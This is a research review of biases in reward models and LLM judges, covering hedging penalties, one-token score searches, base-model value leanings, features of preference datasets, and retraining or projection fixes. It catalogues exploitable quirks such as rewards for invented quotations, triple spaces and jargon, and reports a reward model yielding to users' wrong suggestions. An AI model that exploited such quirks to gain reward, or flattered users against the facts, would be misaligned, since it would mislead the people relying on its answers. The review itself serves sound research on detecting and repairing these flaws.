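A preference for firm wording has the weakest support. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with added expressions of certainty, and −1.86 to statements with added expressions of doubt. Like all five reward models tested by Fein and colleagues, it penalized doubt, but it did not reward added certainty.

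RM-Mistral-7B doesn't consistently reward removing hedges either. When Liu, Bo and colleagues deleted words such as "likely" and "generally" from legal answers that needed them, it scored the original higher in 57.1% of pairs. The paper's example of assertiveness only changes "can" to "should", which also echoes the user's question.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that when two copies of a response were given different confidence scores between 0 and 10, reward models consistently gave higher scores to the copy with the higher confidence, whether the response was good or bad. An answer that claims "roughly 80–90% confidence" may therefore be rewarded for expressing high confidence rather than for hedging. Changing the figure to 30–40% would help to test this. If the reward still rose, the reward model would be responding to the precision of the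 figure, and if it fell, to the level of confidence.

The 80–90% in the example is also made up. The user supplied a real measure of uncertainty, the variation of 2 percentage points, and a careful answer would use it to estimate that most runs should land between about 68% and 72%. The rewritten answer leaves this out and instead gives a probability that the result will be "close" to 70%, without defining "close". This is similar to the invented quotations that Skywork-V2-8B rewards. If retraining taught a reward model to penalize all numerical uncertainty, rather than only invented figures, the careful answer would also get a lower score.

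### Retraining the reward models

The team also tested whether the discovered attributes could help repair a reward model. For each attribute, they took 500 pairs from a public preference set and had GPT-4o add the attribute to the rejected response. They kept a pair only if a second GPT-4o call judged that the chosen response was still better and that only the rejected one had the attribute. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 of 3,000 pairs passed. The team mixed these with the same number of ordinary pairs and trained the reward model on the mix. As a control, they trained another copy on an equal amount of only ordinary data.

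They repeated the whole process for two other reward models and measured accuracy on RewardHackBench, which has 967 test pairs, and JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues' set of 12 injected biases.

| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
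| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

Most of RM-Mistral-7B's 8.5-point gain on RewardHackBench came from ordinary data, which added 6.0 points on its own in the control. The targeted pairs added the other 2.5 points, or 24 more correct test pairs out of 967. They helped more on JudgeBiasBench, where they added 4.4 points beyond the 1.1 from ordinary data. Scores on JudgeBench, which measures general judging ability, changed by less than 2 points for all three reward models.

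One RewardHackBench category, polished answers that hide errors, is close to what the six attributes describe, yet targeted data did not raise RM-Mistral-7B's score there (75.1%, against 75.7% with ordinary data). Targeted data also did worse on answers with fake or padded legal authority (83.3% against 86.4%). It did better on flawed legal reasoning (84.3% against 79.3%), sycophantic answers (78.6% against 72.4%) and answers to the wrong question (74.3% against 69.5%).

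Mirroring and assertiveness might explain the improvement on sycophantic answers, but none of the six has much to do with flawed reasoning. A more likely explanation is that the targeted pairs teach the reward model to rely more on substance in general, because each pair sets a good answer against a bad one that has been made to look better.

The targeted pairs raised the Skywork model's score on RewardHackBench by 0.4 points, or four test pairs. That is too little to count as an effect, because two measurements of the same unmodified reward model differ by eight test pairs. Liu, Bo and colleagues report a score of 71.0% for RM-Mistral-7B, while *RewardExplainer* reports 70.2%.

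The simplest interpretation is that biases of this kind cause few of the errors that remain in a stronger reward model. The Skywork model started almost 7 points ahead of RM-Mistral-7B on RewardHackBench with about a quarter of the parameters. But it had only 528 targeted pairs to learn from, and these were based on a public preference set from Skywork's own developers, so the model may already have learned much of what that material could teach it. RewardHackBench also covers mostly familiar faults and has no category for anything like triple spaces, so a reward model could do well on it and still have such biases.

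## Scoring every possible one-word answer

The searches described so far rely on language models to propose attributes and edit responses. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did not need this help because they limited each answer to a single token, which let them score every possible answer. A token is a piece of text that a language model handles as one unit, such as a word, part of a word, an emoji or a scrap of computer code. Ten reward models each scored every token in their vocabulary as the whole answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

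Nine of the ten reward models came from the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the best one with 2 billion parameters. Six are built on Meta's Llama 3 models, which have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and four on Google's Gemma 2, which has one of about 256,000. All ten are older than Skywork-V2-8B.

The method scores every candidate, including words that nobody would think to test, so it needs no hypothesis about which ones a reward model favours. For example, near the top of one Gemma-based model's ranking was "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The search is exhaustive only for single-token answers, because the Llama vocabulary allows 16 billion answers of two tokens.

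The table shows some of the highest and lowest scores from two reward models by the same developer.

| Reward model | Near the top | Near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | LOVE 4.59, felicity 4.47, sonder 4.22, Wonder 4.19, HOPE 4.16 | Hitler −9.56, murderers −9.50, ransomware −9.38, killers −9.31, pathologist −9.25 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | freedom 3.36, LOVE 3.25, LIFE 3.20, CONNECTION 2.97, imagination 2.84 | .assertFalse −11.44, homosexuals −11.31, jihadists −11.06, .startswith −11.00 |

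### Disagreement between reward models

To see how far the reward models agree with one another and with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things taken from Wikipedia. Visitors had made 1.8 million choices among 7,530 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a slightly reworded version of the site's question.

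Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the share in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, so they agreed on about 78% of pairs. Between a reward model and the website's users, the average was 0.29, so they agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

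Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first. Another ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM's top answer was the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which people had ranked 3,997th. A high leaderboard position didn't mean closer agreement with people. On a related measure of correlation, Christian and colleagues found that the reward model highest on the leaderboard had the lowest agreement with people (0.29), while one in 19th place had the highest (0.54).

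The gap between reward models and people is weak evidence that the models are wrong. The website's users were volunteers who saw pictures and answered a different question ("Which do you rank higher?"). They ranked the universe first, which is defensible, but so are other choices. The disagreement among the reward models is harder to dismiss, since developers often treat them as interchangeable. It may arise because ordinary preference data contains very little information about whether love is greater than freedom, so training can produce different rankings in different models.

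### Positive and negative questions

Christian and colleagues also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever, and matched the tokens with a dictionary that rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). For the positive questions, scores rose with the rating. They rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models for "greatest" and in nine for "best". For "worst", scores changed more steeply among negative words on average, but only five models showed this pattern.

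Christian and colleagues compare the result with a known effect in people, who look at a holiday's attractions when asked which trip to choose and at its drawbacks when asked which to cancel. Human raters are normally asked for the better response, so they suspect that reward models learn too little about the differences between bad ones. That may be true, but the one-word scores don't establish it, because "cancer" and "betrayal" are both wrong answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a good reward model need not score them differently.

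Some answers did well whether the question asked for the best or the worst. "Depends", "disputed", "subjective" and "Impossible" had some of the highest combined scores in several reward models. Fein and colleagues found a penalty for admitted uncertainty, but it doesn't necessarily apply here because their questions, unlike this one, had right answers.

### Common words

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The relationship was statistically significant in all ten reward models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Because positive words are more common in English, Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis with each word's emotional rating held constant. The relationship was then significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

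They take this as a sign that reward models inherit a bias toward common words from their base models, which learn to predict such words. The evidence is mixed at best. For "best", most of the effect disappeared with the adjustment, and the adjustment can't account for how well a word answers the question. "War" is a more common word than "acrimony", but it is also a better answer to the question about the worst thing ever.

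### Words for social groups

GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. GRM-Gemma2-2B scored "blacks" at −9.25, close to its score for "killers". Christian and colleagues also added each token's score as an answer to the "best" question to its score for the "worst" question. Among tokens in both models' vocabularies, "Jews" had the lowest total in the Gemma-based model and "homosexual" had the lowest in the Llama-based one.

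A low score here is not always a fault. A chatbot that named a social group as the worst thing ever should get a very low reward. A group's name is also not a natural answer to the positive question, and harmless words can score just as badly, as "pathologist" did when it tied with "blacks". The comparison with human rankings is better evidence of a fault. Users of EloEverything ranked "Black people" about 203rd of the 7,530 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The gap was similar for "Human sexual activity", which users ranked 45th and the models ranked 5,913th.

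Christian and colleagues suggest that the penalty on words for minorities comes from training for harmlessness. If these words appear mostly in the rejected responses of the preference data, a reward model may learn to penalise the words themselves. The researchers couldn't trace this because developers document their training data poorly. It's also unclear whether the penalty is specific to minorities. "Whites" and "Germans" are also among the 20 answers with the lowest combined scores for GRM-Gemma2-2B, so this reward model may give a low score to any ethnic group as an answer.

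The scores also can't show whether a full answer about, say, Jewish history would lose reward for using the word. Kumar and colleagues come closer to testing that by putting statements of identity in front of complete answers. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle studied opinions on controversial topics instead of single words and found reward models poorly aligned with several demographic groups.

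### Love, freedom and the base model

The two models in the table had the same developer and the same preference data, but one ranked "love" first and the other "freedom". They were built from different base models, the language models that the developer started from. On its own, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variation in how closely the ten rankings matched. But it explained little more once Christian and colleagues took leaderboard position into account, so the first paper gave only weak evidence that reward models inherit biases from their base models.

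In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) put 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative, to the ten reward models and had them score words from a dictionary that psychologists use. The dictionary sorts words into agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "family"). For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For negative questions, the pattern reversed.

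The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium effect that leaves a lot of overlap. Both families give high scores to communion words. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

They then looked for the same split in the base models, which assign a probability to each possible next token. In the mathematics of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of a response by the exponential of its scaled reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities can therefore serve as the reward that would turn one model into the other. Used directly, this ratio gives huge values to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

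score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its logarithm rises by 6.9, but the weighted score is only about 0.000003. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 scores 0.21. Of the 85,517 tokens compared, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters in size.

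The final experiment tested the cause by training new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and preference pairs. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted. With another dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs to bring the two close together. A reward model built on Qwen, which leans even further towards communion than Gemma, still differed from both after training on that many pairs.

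Since the preference data was the same, the remaining difference must come from the base models. This is the firmest result in either paper. It means that a reward model's scores partly reflect something other than the human choices it learned from, and that two reward models with the same base may share quirks that a model with a different base lacks. The difference isn't a bias in the sense of an undesirable preference, because nobody can say that "love" should score higher than "freedom".

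It is less certain how much of this persists in newer reward models. Two older ones still showed a clear gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. However, their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write, which may also preserve its leanings. The Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs had far more data than any model in these experiments.

### From one word to a full answer

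Reward models are trained on complete responses, so a single token is an unusual input for them. Some of the results look like noise. One Llama-based model ranked the programming terms ".Nullable" and "InterruptedException" among its 20 best answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. The 54 questions in the follow-up are also close rewordings of one another, so agreement across them shows that the wording hardly matters, but not that the preference extends to other subjects.

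The main evidence on longer text comes from a search in the first paper, in which Christian and colleagues dropped the request for one word and adapted a method that others had devised for breaking chatbots' safety training. The method starts from a string such as a row of x's and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the reward model's gradients to predict which swaps will change the score most. For GRM-Gemma2-2B, the best string it found for "best thing ever" was built around the words "authentic Love" and scored 9.68. Another high-scoring string was a statement that there is no universal best thing. The worst strings were jumbles of code, with scores as low as −16.97. In searches limited to two or three tokens, "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring strings for both the greatest and the worst thing.

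These results match the one-word rankings, and in the follow-up Christian and colleagues call them preliminary evidence that the findings extend to longer text. But the highest-scoring strings are ungrammatical fragments that no chatbot would write, and the published examples come from one small reward model. They are weaker evidence about ordinary responses than the Skywork search results, despite that search's problems with rewriters.

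A more direct test would use counterfactual pairs, made by rewriting ordinary advice about a career or a move abroad so that one version stresses independence and the other stresses family and friends. If the preference carries over, the Llama-based reward models should favour the independence version more than the Gemma-based ones do. Christian and colleagues have released the reward models from their training experiments, so anyone could run this test with little compute on models that differ only in their base.

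## Unexpected preferences in the data that reward models learn from

Some of a reward model's leanings come from its base model, as Christian and colleagues showed with "love" and "freedom". Others come from the preference data, which researchers can search for candidate biases before training a reward model on it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven widely used preference datasets this way, without a preset list of features.

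### Turning differences between responses into features

The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one response's list from the other's gives a list that represents how the two differ, but the individual numbers in it are hard to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, makes the difference readable by learning to rebuild each list from recurring patterns called features. This one has 32 features and is "sparse" because it uses only about four of them for any one pair. That limit pushes each feature towards one specific difference that appears in many pairs, such as emojis in one response and none in the other. The autoencoder's input doesn't include which response won.

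GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of the feature. It does this five times with different pairs. GPT-5 mini then reads 300 new pairs and marks which response fits each description better. Movva and colleagues keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if that correlation could be due to chance. The average correlation was only 0.33, so a description captures just part of what its feature responds to. The researchers advise reading the pairs as well.

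They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions. The table counts the features that have a reliable description, and how many of those also predict the label (the response the dataset marks as better).

| Dataset | Source of the pairs | Described features | Predict the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Website visitors' votes between two chatbots | 22 | 7 |
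| Community Alignment | Choices among four responses that one model wrote to reflect diverse values | 31 | 29 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness | 24 | 15 |
| PRISM | Conversations about values with 21 models | 23 | 13 |
| Reddit | Comments, with upvotes as the label | 25 | 12 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Comparisons focused on safety | 16 | 7 |
| Tulu 3 | A mixture of preference data | 19 | 15 |

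### Estimating a feature's effect

A formula much like Bradley and Terry's then estimates how each feature affects the label:

P(first response chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·z + c·L)))

Here z is the feature's value and L is the difference in word count. Length has its own term, so a feature does not appear to matter just because it occurs in longer answers. The reported effect is the change in win rate, which is the first response's win rate when it has the feature minus its win rate when the other response has it. The order of the responses is random, so a change of −34 points means that, at equal length, the response with the feature wins about 33% of the time and the other response wins 67%.

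These effects are correlations, not results from counterfactual pairs, which is a serious problem for inferring what raters were thinking. It matters less for predicting a reward model's biases, because the model learns from the same correlations.

The features also miss a lot of the preferences in the data. On average, they achieve about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, but the share is 93% on LMArena and only 30% on HH-RLHF. Increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct differences found in Community Alignment from 24 to 72. Even then, a quirk as rare as triple spaces would probably not get its own feature.

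### What the labels reward

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
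| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Ends with a question like "Anything else?" | +8 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Mentions children | +8 | 6% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Doesn't mention being an AI | +8 | 15% |

The penalty for sustainability is the oddest large effect. The raters seem to have disliked responses that raised the subject when it was irrelevant. In one pair, the user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response opens by saying that sustainability should come first. In another, a user who wants to build a website gets advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. The raters' politics probably don't explain the penalty, since 75% of them place themselves in the centre or on the left.

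Other effects in the same dataset fit this explanation. Responses did better if they didn't emphasise community ties (+20), technology (+19) or money (+14). The model that wrote the responses had instructions to show diverse values, so it often forced a theme into an answer that didn't need one. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could apply the penalty even to questions about sustainability, though they didn't test this.

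Two of the HH-RLHF effects resemble biases in trained reward models. The penalty for uncertainty matches what Fein and colleagues found in five reward models, and the gain for a generic closing question is similar to Skywork-V2-8B's reward for "Hope this helps!". Reward models could learn biases like these from the labels. Another Skywork bias, the reward for opening with "As an AI, I provide objective analysis", conflicts with the PRISM results, in which raters marked down both talk of being an AI and refusals to take a position.

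Raters can also disagree in ways that an average doesn't show. Using prose instead of lists has the largest penalty in the table, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the Community Alignment raters prefer prose.

### Conflicts between datasets

The datasets disagree most sharply about harmful requests:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |
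| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features in this table are not identical. For a fairer comparison, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 mini mark the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A critical stance helped on Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment. Developers often train reward models on mixtures of such datasets, so the proportions of the mixture may affect a model's preferences in unintended ways.

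Movva and colleagues tested whether the LMArena votes against refusals affect a reward model. They took up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winner and the loser, and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the edited data. On the safety questions in *RewardBench 2*, the model trained on the original votes picked the right response 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance. With 1,000 labels swapped, it scored 46.2%, and its results on the other questions hardly changed. A small group of labels therefore caused much of the unsafe preference, though the model trained on the swapped labels still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

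### Asking a language model for the reasons

In an earlier paper, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tried to compress a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, such as "select the more polite output". A language model read the labelled pairs directly, one at a time, and proposed principles that would explain each choice. The procedure then merged near-duplicates, tested how often each principle picked the response that people picked, and kept the best few.

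Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a human dataset to test whether the principles came from the data or from the language model's assumptions. GPT-4o's choices matched 27% of the reversed labels without principles, but 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs when it was given principles drawn from 65 pairs.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using each method's top ten features per dataset. Of the 50 autoencoder features, 43 predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles did at least as well on PKU-SafeRLHF, but on LMArena they missed the preference for unsafe responses. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering with creativity and clarity. A language model that has to explain one choice will usually give a sensible reason, so this approach is poor at finding strange preferences.

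*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, July 2026) also starts from a language model's reasons. The model lists reasons for choosing each of two options, condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "public" to "private", and scores the options on each. The dimensions captured 14 to 17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but 6% for chatbot responses, so the reasons left out most of the ways responses differ.

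Their method is useful for tracing a preference to its source because it involves asking the person. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, participants made a choice, saw what the system would infer from it, and corrected the inferences. The corrections improved predictions of their later choices. Nobody seems to have tried this with people who rate chatbot responses. It could show whether a rater who rejected the eco-friendly outfit really dislikes sustainability.

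### Autoencoders inside a reward model

A sparse autoencoder can also break down a reward model's internal activity instead of response embeddings. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) did this with an old 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. They looked for features whose removal changed the score, then wrote prompts to test those features. The model penalised web addresses so heavily that a made-up address scored lower than an unrelated fact about Paris. It also rewarded adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer.

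These two quirks seem to have different sources. A commenter on the post counted strings in the training data and concluded that the counts readily explained the penalty on web addresses. For the thank-you phrase, someone replied that the assistant in the training data probably never says it, though nobody had checked. If so, the labels could not have taught the model to reward that phrase directly.

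Two later projects used autoencoders to control reward models more than to search them for biases. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features, so anyone can read a feature's weight and change it. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) ranked features by how much more active they were in chosen responses than in rejected ones. GPT-4o then picked out 32 that concern safety, and the researchers used these to find preference pairs worth removing. Selecting only safety features deliberately discards the other features that separate chosen from rejected responses, which are the ones someone looking for unexpected biases would want to keep.

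Before settling on their evolutionary search, Wang and colleagues used autoencoders on reward models to look for undesirable features that raise the reward. They found this approach "not as fruitful", though they still think it deserves more work. They give no details, so the reason is unclear.

The direct contribution of a reward model's internal component to the score can be a misleading measure of its importance, so it can't replace testing what happens when the component is changed. *reward-lens* (2026) compared two ways of ranking components by importance. One reads off each component's direct contribution to the final score, and the other swaps the component's activity between responses and measures how the score changes. The rankings would have a correlation near 1 if the methods agreed, but the average was −0.26 for a Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

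### A feature that tracked finished answers

A feature can also separate good responses from bad ones for a reason unrelated to its label. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues give a clear example in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026). They hoped to find features of good reasoning, so they collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on a language model's activity as the model read them.

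All the features together showed almost no separation between the groups. Their silhouette score, which measures how cleanly groups separate, was 0.005, where 1 is the best possible and 0 means that the groups overlap. The selected features scored 0.79, but the researchers had selected them because they separated the groups. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text, without the reward-sorted attempts, found no separation.

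They then tested a much cruder classifier that used only an attempt's length, whether it closed its reasoning section, and whether it put a final answer in a box. Given one good and one bad attempt, this classifier would rank the good one higher about 70% of the time. That figure is imprecise, with a spread of 20 points, but the differences in individual cues are clear. Much of what looked like good reasoning was just that the attempt had finished, as 99% of the good attempts had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones.

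Controlling for length would not have solved this, because length alone gives only 60%. The same could happen in preference data if many rejected responses break off early. A feature described as "offers a clear conclusion" could then predict the labels among responses of equal length, even if raters only disliked text that was cut off. The remedy is to check whether simple properties of the text, such as whether it is cut off, explain the labels before trusting a more interesting description.

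### Raters, datasets and reward models as sources of bias

A reward model may favour something odd because the raters really preferred it. The votes against refusals on LMArena are probably an example, and they show that people can genuinely prefer something developers don't want. The preference may instead be a labelling artefact, caused by how the responses or votes were collected, as with sustainability. Or the reward model may have added a shortcut that isn't in the labels.

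Three tests would tell these apart. The table lists the result to expect from each test in a clear case and the repair that would follow.

| | Real preference | Labelling artefact | Shortcut added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the feature predict the training labels? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do new raters prefer it in counterfactual pairs on varied prompts? | Yes | No | No |
| Does changing the relevant labels and retraining remove it? | Yes | Yes | No |
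| Likely repair | Overrule the labels | Collect pairs where the feature is relevant | Add pairs that vary only the feature |

Movva and colleagues ran the first of these tests on seven datasets and the third for refusals. They have only indirect evidence on the second, from explanations that some Community Alignment raters wrote for their choices. At least one of the four features active in a pair matched the rater's explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four inactive features. This shows that raters often noticed these features, but not that they would want them rewarded everywhere.

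A fourth test is to train different base models on identical labels, as Christian and colleagues did. Comparing finished reward models is less informative. For example, *reward-lens* reports that the Skywork model penalises confidence and formatting while ArmoRM rewards both, but the two models also differ in design and training data.

Nobody appears to have published even the first test for the biases in Skywork-V2-8B. The triple-space bias looks like a shortcut. Few chatbots write with triple spaces, and preference data can't teach a reward model about a feature that never varies within a pair. The bias toward invented quotations is harder to classify. Raters who can't check a quotation may prefer the answer that has one, then change their minds when they learn it is made up. Showing people the same pairs before and after telling them which quotations are invented would settle whether the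 reward model learned this preference from human error or introduced it.

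## Repeat tests on other reward models and on frontier judges

Each search covered only a few scorers, so any bias it found could be specific to them. The biases involving triple spaces and invented quotations were found in one reward model, those involving prestige style and quantified uncertainty in *RewardExplainer* were found in another, and the BiasScope biases were found in seven small judges. Other groups have tested different scorers for similar biases, using attributes they chose in advance. Some kinds of bias appear in nearly every scorer tested, while the evidence for others still comes from a single model.

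### Penalties for admitting doubt

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, but only one of them, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), is a strong model from outside Skywork. Three belong to the Skywork-V2 family, including Skywork-V2-8B itself. The remaining one, an older model built on DeBERTa, scores 26.4% on *RewardBench 2*, where guessing gives 25%.

All five models lost accuracy when only the right answer began with a hedge, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The table shows each model's loss, averaged over four datasets, before and after a correction explained in the next part.

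| Reward model | Accuracy lost, in points | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI, 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |

DeBERTa lost little accuracy, probably because it was already close to guessing. On school mathematics, Skywork-V2-8B chose the hedged right answer over the unhedged wrong one in only 26.5% of pairs.

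When both answers were wrong, the reward models still preferred the unhedged version in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was the AllenAI model, which preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time on a set of trivia questions with plausible wrong answers. These tests used one hedging phrase and very short answers, so the penalty for hedging could be quite different in an ordinary conversation.

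### Correcting a reward model along one direction

The correction works on the reward model's final internal state, the list of numbers h that its last layer turns into a score. Fein and colleagues average h over several hundred hedged answers, subtract the average for the same answers without the hedge, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for hedging. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

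h′ = h − (p·h) p

If the last layer is linear, with weights w, the correction changes the reward by −(p·h)(w·p). Suppose a hedged answer lies 4 units along p and the last layer subtracts 0.5 points per unit. The hedge then lowers the reward by 2 points, and the correction adds those points back.

The method needs no retraining and had little effect on average accuracy on *RewardBench 2*, which was 70.1% before correction and between 69.3% and 70.1% after, depending on the correction. But it can change the scale of the rewards. In one Skywork model, correcting for hedging cut the average gap between the better and worse responses from 20.2 points to 5.2, so anyone training a policy on the corrected rewards would probably need to rescale them.

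The same method mostly worked for length. The AllenAI model picked the right solution to a mathematics problem 81.2% of the time when that solution was concise and 56.2% when it was wordy. The correction raised its accuracy on wordy solutions to 75.5%. For Skywork-V2-8B, the gain from 67.7% to 69.8% was too small to be significant.

The correction did not reduce sycophancy. On multiple-choice mathematics questions that the AllenAI model would otherwise have got right, it gave in to a wrong suggestion from the user 75.6% of the time before the correction and 88.7% afterwards. Correct suggestions fixed 96.3% of its mistakes before the correction but only 27.6% afterwards. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user is too entangled with useful information for one direction to separate them. A user's suggestion is evidence about the answer, so a reward model that ignored it altogether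 would also be wrong.

### Answer order and the style of particular models

Two of the biases that Fein and colleagues report were new for reward models. One involves the order of the options in a question. They wrote the options into the question as a sentence and compared accuracy when the correct option came first with accuracy when it came last. The four newer models generally did better when it came first, and DeBERTa did better when it came last. For Skywork-V2-8B, the gap was 24.3 points on school mathematics, 1.8 on a broad knowledge test and zero on a third dataset. The correction only reduced the 24.3-point gap to 19.1. This bias differs from LLM judges' well-known bias towards answers in a certain position, because the order is in the user's question and the reward model receives only one answer at a time.

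The other new bias is towards text that sounds like a particular language model. To measure it, the researchers took 4,800 responses and calculated the probability each of ten language models assigned to the text. For each model, they subtracted the median for the other nine to measure how typical the text was of that model, then correlated the result with the reward. The average correlation, ignoring the sign, was only 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model. The largest was 0.37, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in the rewards' ranking.

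All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they did not consistently favour the style of their own base model. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, for instance, had a correlation of 0.06 with the style of its base model and 0.17 with that of a Llama model. The evidence for a bias is weaker here than for hedging because the test didn't use counterfactual pairs. All three Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of Llama 2, but that text may simply be worse, since Llama 2 dates from 2023. Removing one direction didn't reliably make a model's style harder to detect, so this bias too has no simple correction.

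### Jargon and the labels behind it

The finding that Skywork-V2-8B scores technical asides highly has better support. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three LLM judges on five preset features, including jargon. Overall, the scorers' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The reward models did worse than chance on jargon and vagueness, while the LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness.

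The four reward models were built on different base models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, but all were trained on the same Skywork preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues searched 2,500 pairs from that data for the source of the biases. When only one response in a pair used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one had a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. In the counterfactual pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The researchers infer that reward models amplify small imbalances in the data.

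Some of this amplification may come from counting wins instead of measuring reward gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 54.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.18. A reward model that had learned this gap would still choose the jargon version in every counterfactual pair, where nothing else differs, because any gap above zero counts as a win. A high win rate in these pairs therefore shows that the model favours jargon when all else is equal, but not that it exaggerated the preference in the labels. The average reward gaps would show how much amplification there is.

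The researchers changed the reward models' preferences by training them further on altered data. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature and added the feature to the rejected response. After this training, the models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. It rose slightly for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models already liked lists about as much as people did.

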